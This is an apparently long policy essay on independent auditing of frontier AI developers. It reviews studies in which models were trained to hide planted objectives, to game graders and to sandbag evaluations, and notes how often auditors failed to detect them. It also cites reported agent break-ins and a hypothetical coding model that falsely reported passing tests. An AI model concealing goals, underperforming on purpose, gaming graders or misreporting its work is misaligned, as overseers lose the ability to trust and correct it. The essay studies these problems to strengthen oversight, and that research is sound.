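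The researchers trained these lie-detection probes on lies that a model told because it was instructed to deceive. When they tested the probes on other kinds of lie, the average score with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they normally gave, and the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. In that test, probes with access to the hidden layers did slightly worse than probes with access to only the word probabilities, perhaps because the extra detail tied them more closely to the lies they were trained on. An evaluator looking for a model that deceives people on its own initiative has few confirmed examples to train on, so she has to rely on probes trained on other kinds of lie.

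Goyal and colleagues point out that three tasks can't represent every audit. Two of the tasks also used tiny models with five inputs each. For their trade-off charts, the researchers kept the best of 64 runs on the test examples, which an auditor with one attempt can't do. But a cleverer method might beat their probes with the same resources.

The fairness result applies quite well to the developer from the earlier hypothetical, whose model refused 194 of 200 hacking requests. If staff had drawn those 200 at random from a much larger set, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. With 10,000 requests and the same share of failures, the range would shrink to about 2.7 to 3.4 per cent. The auditor can send that many requests without seeing inside the model, but she needs an account that the developer won't suspend. Neither the extra requests nor access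 to the hidden layers would reveal the earlier round of tests that the developer left out of its system card. She would need the company's records for that, and Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to records.

### Looking for a planted flaw

In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran an "auditing game" in which four teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the automatic graders used in training, and then to conceal this objective. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its replies, and it failed.

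This is the best-known evidence for deep access, but it rests on one model and one unsuccessful team. The three winning teams also had both the model's weights and its training data, which contained documents bearing on the hidden objective. Their success may be a better argument for giving evaluators training data than for letting them inspect weights. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI does include some training data.

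Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could play thousands of times. They made 56 versions of a language model, planting in each one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and training it not to admit to the behaviour. The agent questioned each model, usually with the help of one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and won if any was right.

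With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and none of them examined the audited model's internals. The best tool had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58 per cent. Another had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In one case the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover that the model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise.

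The tools for looking inside the models were less reliable. On the easiest models to audit, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained hardest to keep quiet, success was almost four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. One tool adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3 per cent because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

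But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since replaced, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often ignored or misunderstood good evidence. A stronger agent or a skilled human might make better use of the same tools. The three best tools were "black-box" in the sense that they did not show the agent the model's internals, but an ordinary chat customer can't use them, because she can't choose the first words of the model's reply or make it write her next message. A developer could switch these features on for an auditor without revealing how the model works inside, so they are a small request for evaluators to make.

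Later work gives no simple rule for when access to a model's internals helps. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in medical models and asked an agent to find them. All three methods of looking inside the models helped with racial bias, but steering the models' internal activity lowered the agent's recovery of age bias by 0.21. Without any access to internals, the agent found bias much more easily in the models that mentioned it most often in their written reasoning. This supports evaluators who ask for raw reasoning, as Transluce has at OpenAI.

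*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, which Britain's AI Security Institute ran with partners to test whether auditors can spot a model that deliberately does badly on tests. One team prepared five models: two that were hiding their abilities and three that were harmless but had odd habits. The other team first had 160 hours of work, equivalent to a week for four people, to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five correctly, and wrongly concluded that all three harmless models were hiding their abilities.

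The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models. They caught a model they had missed, but still classified only two of five correctly, which is worse than the average result of random guessing. The people who prepared the models were trying to fool them, so this was closer to auditing a dishonest developer than a careless one. Retraining on a single correct worked example did restore the full performance of every model that was hiding its abilities. It sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing too, so the auditors could not use it to prove which ones were. An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need that proof. She can retrain the model and measure the result, if the developer lets her.

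### What each level of access can support

An auditor can claim only as much as her access allows. Brundage and colleagues applied this idea in four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4, which combine access with time and independence. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | A conclusion she could support | What she could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
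| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a little internal information; written statements from the company | In three weeks of testing, she found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paper and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; all safeguards removable; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; interviews with staff | She reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this launch | Systems she did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
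| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; training data; safety-related internal messages; anyone she wants to interview | Records of computing power show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several separately chosen teams | The company kept to its limits, even if it was trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

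In the hacking case, an AAL-1 auditor could rerun the 200 requests and try her own, but she would largely have to take the developer's word that there had been no other tests. AAL-2 is intended partly to catch companies that report only their favourable results. An AAL-2 auditor would sample the testing logs, read the release decisions and interview the staff who ran the tests.

The levels also account for the possibility that an audit is right about the model it covers but wrong about the company, which deep access to a single model can't prevent. For example, an auditor could correctly certify a developer's public chatbot in the same month that a less restricted internal prototype attacks another company. Audit findings also go out of date quickly. If the developer relaxes a filter the week after an AAL-1 audit, the auditor's finding may no longer hold, and she won't necessarily hear of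 the change.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in common methods and in protecting secrets. METR's recent work at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in length and included staff interviews, but METR was studying the pace of research, not the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, both only with heavy investment. Given the access that developers gave outsiders this autumn, even early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3.

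Nobody has tested the scheme by auditing the same company at different levels and comparing the findings. Brundage and colleagues drew on the experience of other industries, and the levels are best read as expert judgement about what evidence each claim needs. Still, the ordering makes sense. For example, the Hugging Face reviewers reached firmer conclusions as OpenAI gave them more transcripts, without looking inside a model.

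Brundage and colleagues also require more independence at each level. An AAL-1 auditor makes the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures. AAL-2 requires cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an auditing firm may not depend too heavily on one client. From AAL-3, the developer may no longer pay for the audit. The best evidence for that payment rule comes from a study of factories.

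### Auditors who could see everything

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules include sensible-looking safeguards. Auditors need technical qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years. They can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they can lose the certificate for filing false reports.

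The factories chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

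- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

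To check audits under the old rules, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the other plants. Auditors there reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance but not be so low that they might have raised suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

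Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change, because many firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more honestly at the plants that did not choose or pay them.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at plants under the old rules. Most of the improvement was in waste water. It came largely from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The size of the result depends partly on a few extremely polluted plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though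 Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. They expect the rules to depend on one another. An auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories chose their auditors, even with some re-checks, and auditors couldn't afford to take the samples if the fee were too low.

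### Who checks the auditors?

The United States has tried a different remedy for financial audits. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected the auditors' work. Its reports give the number of audits in which the firm gathered too little evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), the audit industry's own body, reports that only one restatement of accounts was linked to the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025.

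The firms still fell short fairly often. Across all the firms inspected, 46 per cent of inspected audits were faulty in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. For the four largest firms, the rate was 26 per cent in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, according to Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025. Audits of brokerage firms were worse, with a rate of 66 per cent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower.

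Auditors with a legal right to see a company's books often fail to look at enough of them. They can also look at the wrong thing, as PwC's favourable reports on Facebook's privacy controls show.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the improvement came from better audits or more lenient inspections. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37 per cent to 28 and then to 5, and the post puts the odds of the last drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the four firms' combined rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the inspector, had replaced all but one of the inspector's board members and cut its budget and staff. The post suggests that the firms may have persuaded the board or the commission to remove some findings, but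 acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### From factories and accounts to AI

AI auditors can easily face the same conflict of interest. Under the Illinois Act the developer will choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, and the Act's main protections are rules about competence, financial interests and pay that depends on results. Gujarat had rules about competence, rotation and false reporting, yet much of the auditing there was fabricated. AI evaluators have more of a public reputation to lose than a small firm selling cheap certificates, so it would be a mistake to assume that 29 per cent of their findings are false. But many of the auditors in Gujarat reported honestly once they no longer lost customers by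 doing so.

Random assignment would be much harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and they have different skills, so assigning Apollo's work to Transluce by lottery would waste the skills of both. A developer would also object, with some reason, if the lottery chose a firm that had just spent three months working inside its closest rival.

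A pollution reading is also easier to check than a finding about an AI model. Two teams can measure the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment and expect roughly the same number. But if they test whether a model would deceive its developers, they may use different methods, and the sandbagging game suggests that both could be wrong. The developer may also have changed the model between tests, or cut off access to it, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

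The trial also depended on a regulator that acted on what it learned. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of the plants. Plants cleaned up because an honest report could cost them money. An honest report on an AI developer will have less effect where no official can act on it.

Re-checks are probably the easiest part to borrow for the simpler AI tests. A developer could keep a sealed copy of the version its auditor examined, and a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's tests without warning. That would catch an auditor who skipped the work or misreported a refusal rate. No American body yet inspects AI auditors this way, although Brundage and colleagues want one modelled on the PCAOB. Duflo and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the benefit would be small if developers adopted re-checks but still chose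 their own auditors.

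## Should outside participation be compulsory?

The few companies that train the most capable models should probably have to admit outside auditors. Critics do not need a right of entry, because published rules and results would serve most of their purposes. People who sue can already compel evidence, though usually only after a harm and a fight over whether they have a case. A legal duty to admit auditors would still leave open who picks them and what happens when a developer calls a finding a trade secret.

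Two of the largest developers now accept some compulsion. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Australia's government announced in November that it would pass a law requiring frontier companies to allow independent evaluation, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it has published no draft law or start date.

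The Trump administration prefers promises to requirements. On 3 December the six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

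### Why promises may not be enough

A developer that can withdraw an invitation influences the report before anyone writes it, as METR's footnote about future invitations showed. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, says that what the companies disclose depends on their goodwill. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) adds that the public can't know what companies choose not to disclose. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. No outside institution would have discovered this if Anthropic had kept quiet. The problem is real, though Freedman has a stake in the remedy because he runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers.

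Requiring outside participation would solve only part of the problem. Audits were compulsory in Gujarat, but many were false because the factories chose and paid the auditors. An auditor might have missed the Anthropic break-ins, since the company had missed them. A company may also share more with a reviewer it trusts than with one the law requires.

The public also bears much of the cost when a developer's checks fail. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made this point about the Accord, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Suppose a deep review costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. On average, it prevents $10 million in damage. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, it saves $1 million, which is less than the review costs, so it has a financial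 reason to skip the review.

One alternative to requiring outside review is to make companies pay the full cost of accidents, so that they buy reviews voluntarily. Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer's safety loses its own money. This gives insurers a better incentive than certifiers have to judge safety accurately. Brundage also hopes that insurers or investors might demand audits even if no law requires them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

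But insurers have little data on AI losses, and some are already excluding AI from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophes too large for private insurers, like the one for nuclear accidents. The public would then again pay for the worst accidents, so insurance seems better suited to supplementing compulsory audits than replacing them.

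The argument for compulsory participation that appeals most to developers is about competition. If one company waits four weeks for an outside review and its rival doesn't, the rival can take its customers. A rule that binds both companies removes that disadvantage. In 2023, the White House collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, but it created no mechanism to check whether they kept them.

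A common rule works only on companies the law can reach. Illinois can't audit a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models for anyone to download. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes forbidding American cloud companies to offer uncertified foreign models and keeping a registry of downloadable models that have passed tests. He concedes that a determined individual could get round this, but thinks businesses account for most use. Other countries could apply the same pressure to American developers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits.

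Finally, adversaries find things that friendly reviewers miss. California's Attorney General learned of more cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents than outside researchers had found. Elon Musk has gone further, suggesting that American and Chinese developers test each other's models. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also see each other's products early.

Critics with no commercial interest face a different obstacle. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, many researchers never report the flaws they find because they lack legal protection, and others tell only one developer when several have the same flaw. But adversaries look for whatever helps their own side, and a company could fund a "critic" to harass its competitor. Protecting critics from retaliation would therefore be defensible,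 but giving every opponent a right to take part in safety reviews would be hard to justify.

### Objections to compulsion

Developers worry most about leaks. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic feared that publishing METR's evidence would give competitors a roadmap, and this fear is stronger if a company can't turn away an auditor it distrusts. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict controls. A developer could let only part of the audit team read the most sensitive files, on its own premises, or use an AI system to summarise files that no outsider may read. These controls should protect well enough against theft. It is harder to control where auditors work next, so cooling-off periods matter more for them than for most consultants.

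Auditors could also leak dangerous capabilities, such as a method for getting a model to design a weapon. This risk justifies restricting what they publish rather than their access, since an auditor can report that a safeguard fails without explaining how to break it.

Compulsory outside reviews can delay releases. A developer that released eight models a year and waited 30 days for each review would spend 240 days waiting if the reviews ran one after another. It could run its own checks at the same time, so the added delay would be shorter. Illinois avoids most of the delay by requiring a yearly audit of the company instead of a review of each model, but a yearly audit can't stop a dangerous release. Brundage and colleagues would check slow-changing things, such as governance, periodically and add reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Preventing harm through review requires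 some waiting, which is easier to justify for a model that crosses a danger threshold than for a minor update.

There are also too few auditors. Six companies are looking for one this month. Brundage's institute planned to raise $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year including overheads, while Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million. Freedman and Hadfield expect a legal requirement to create the profession, and over a decade they are probably right. In the first two years, though, the requirement could also attract firms that sell cheap certificates, so Illinois was sensible to delay its own until 2028.

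The cost of audits may favour large companies. A columnist in the Financial Express, writing about India, warns against burdening small firms with rules designed for technology giants. This isn't a serious problem at Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million, because Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for a basic audit, $600,000, is 0.12 per cent of that revenue. Large companies gain a bigger advantage if they write the rules. Thomas notes that the existing members of a standards body would have an interest in drawing its boundaries to suit themselves.

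Some officials and executives distrust the evaluators' politics. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and worries a great deal about AI catastrophe. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

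These ties deserve disclosure, but government evaluators have political problems too. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. Several auditors with different backers would be safer than one supposedly neutral auditor.

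Compulsory audits can also become a formality that mainly produces reports if the law doesn't require developers to fix the faults found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected people about failed checks, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibility. She is therefore asking for more compulsion than an audit requirement alone.

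The objection about lawsuits is the hardest to answer. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and people have already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. If staff expect an auditor's report to be cited in a lawsuit, they will write less down and tell the auditor less.

Aviation offers a partial answer. Pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. CSIS wants an AI incident database on this model. American law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, but families can still obtain the underlying facts. An AI law could protect an auditor's opinions in the same way and leave test results, logs and staff messages open to discovery. In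 Australia, an official review held after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, but Piper Alderman notes that the government's plan doesn't limit how officials may use those reports.

### One finding, three claims

Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 tasks in which a coding model told the user that its program had passed all the tests. In 30 of them, the model had never run the tests. She traces this to training, where an automatic grader rewarded reports of success without checking them. She also finds messages showing that staff knew in March, a month before release. The developer says its grader is a trade secret, so the whole finding must stay private.

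The auditor has the strongest claim to secret material, because she can't explain the fault without the grader's code, the training logs and the March messages, and nobody else is likely to connect them. But she would know the details a rival would most like to copy, so she should accept the strictest confidentiality duties.

A critic needs to know what the developer promised about honesty, that the model gave false reports in 30 of 1,000 tasks, and why anything is missing from the public account. With that information, she can run 10,000 tasks of her own on the public product to see whether the rate holds, so she doesn't need the grader. She also needs the rules officials use to review models, which the White House still refuses to publish.

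The litigant is a clinic that lost patient records after installing a program that the model's output described as tested. Its lawyers need evidence about that program and what staff knew in March. If their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, they can get this evidence through discovery, possibly along with parts of the grader. The published figure would help the complaint survive. Because the figure is useful to both the critic and the litigant, the developer has a reason to hide it that has nothing to do with competitors.

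### Who should pick the auditor?

Letting the developer choose is the easiest design to introduce, and the companies will introduce it this month. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a stronger version, in which the government defines acceptable outcomes and licenses competing firms to check them. Developers who opt in get legal benefits. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five such firms, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

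The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would still typically choose and pay their certifiers. The government could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, but that threat is weak when disasters are rare. A certifier that wrongly approved a model with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years.

If a regulator picks the auditor, as the European Commission can, the auditor may have to please the regulator instead of the developer. Thomas argues that American agencies offer little protection from politics now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. An administration could send a friendly auditor to one company and a hostile one to its rival.

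Choosing auditors by lot avoids both kinds of favouritism, and it worked in Gujarat as part of a package of reforms. Because there are so few auditors of frontier AI, a regulator could draw lots among the three or four accredited firms with the right skills and no conflict of interest, or use the lottery only to choose who re-checks the first auditor's work.

Government evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, might see the grader in full, but they might also be the people least able to talk about it. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. Pay is another problem, because Congress doesn't let civil servants earn as much as AI engineers.

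### The industry body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was then running it, published a proposal for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and plans to spend more time on policy.

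In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that would set benchmarks defining a frontier model. Developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattack and biological capabilities, and signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Outside auditors would help with the assessments.

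Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and even David Sacks, who has generally opposed technology regulation, saw merit in it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei preferred something tougher, a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Anthropic's later draft bill is milder, since the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory review, and for independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards.

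FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that its former enforcement chief thinks its fines are too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it applied the label to none, although a consultancy that works with securities lawyers counted at least 13 that deserved it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) acknowledges the complaint that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable, but defends them on the ground that federal rulemaking is too slow for frontier AI.

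The body that developers are now building lacks the government half of the model. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would have no government oversight, and nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

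The companies had wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to 李's Chinese article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. The article also reports that the working group has considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, though possibly no one has approached her. If she accepted, she would advise the body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor.

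Brokerage firms obey FINRA because they generally can't sell securities to the public without joining, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission can step in if FINRA fails. Without compulsory membership or a supervisor, the new authority would be closer to a trade association that runs good tests. Thomas's design would provide both. Independent governors would outnumber industry's by two or three, and each would need majority support from both groups. If the authority failed to write a rule the supervising agency requested, the agency would write its own. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the work, so no single developer could threaten the budget.

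The Cato Institute objects that people use "FINRA for AI" to cover too many functions. Setting standards, inspecting laboratories, judging disputes and suspending releases raise different constitutional questions, so Congress can't simply copy one institution. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI body would probably need similar government review before it could expel a developer for withholding a file.

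Trade secrets would cause a more basic difficulty. Under Thomas's plan, a developer could appeal a ruling about its grader to the board, which would include governors elected by the developer's competitors. Only the independent governors could reasonably hear such a case.

### Who decides what is secret?

Most of these designs determine who finds a fault, but not whether the public hears of it. One remedy is a rule, set in advance, that every public report must give the result, its size, a general description of the cause and the date managers learned of it. Formulas, code and attack methods would go into a confidential annex for the board and the regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar split between public and full reports. In the grader case, the dispute would then be only about whether "the grader rewarded reports of success without checking them" is a general description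 or a technical detail that belongs in the annex.

Someone neutral has to decide what to withhold when disclosure could enable harm. A Financial Express columnist proposes giving that decision to an independent reviewer with security expertise. The public version would still record the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement.

The grader is more a commercial secret than a security risk, so the referee would need a further test, such as whether a competitor would learn something useful that it couldn't find out by using the product. The scoring formula passes that test. The figure of 30 in 1,000 fails, since any customer could measure it, and so do the March messages once their technical details are removed. The referee would also need a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, because a developer could otherwise win by disputing everything until the model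 was obsolete. The closest equivalent in a federal bill is the FRONTIER Act's review of disputed redactions, although a political appointee would conduct it.

The developer will have lawyers for this argument, but a critic usually can't afford any. California's utilities regulator deals with a similar imbalance by making utilities pay the costs of consumer groups whose arguments contribute substantially to a decision. An AI law could do the same for a public-interest expert who reads the annex under a confidentiality order and argues for disclosure. Auditors need independent funding too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessor organisations as small and at risk of depending financially on the companies they test.

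The table follows the grader finding through each design, assuming that the others are absent.

| Design | Who rules on the secrecy claim | What the public probably learns | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor picked by the developer | The developer, within the contract | That the report has redactions | The auditor softens the finding to keep her client |
| Auditor picked by a regulator | The regulator | Whatever the regulator chooses to publish | Political choice of auditor |
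| Auditor picked by lot | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | An honest conclusion with gaps | The lottery picks someone without the right skills |
| Government evaluators inside | Officials, under secrecy law | Perhaps only that the developer delayed or changed the model | Officials know everything and can say little |
| Industry body | Its staff, then its board | A pass, a fail or a list of conditions | Rivals see the secret, or members protect one another |
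| Published rules with confidential annexes | The developer first, under fixed categories | The figure, the general cause and the March date | The developer describes everything as recipe |
| Neutral referee | The referee | Much the same, with reasons for each gap | Delay, or a referee with too little technical knowledge |
| Funding for public-interest participants | Whoever ruled before | More only if the argument succeeds | Nobody lets the funded expert see the file |

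The designs would work better together than alone. An auditor chosen by a regulator, or by lot from a short list, would have little reason to soften the findings. Fixed categories would settle most of the report, so a referee would need to rule only on the remaining sentences. Only the change in how auditors are chosen would require Congress to legislate. The six companies that promised to hire auditors by 31 December could write the categories, a referee and a two-week deadline into the auditors' contracts now.
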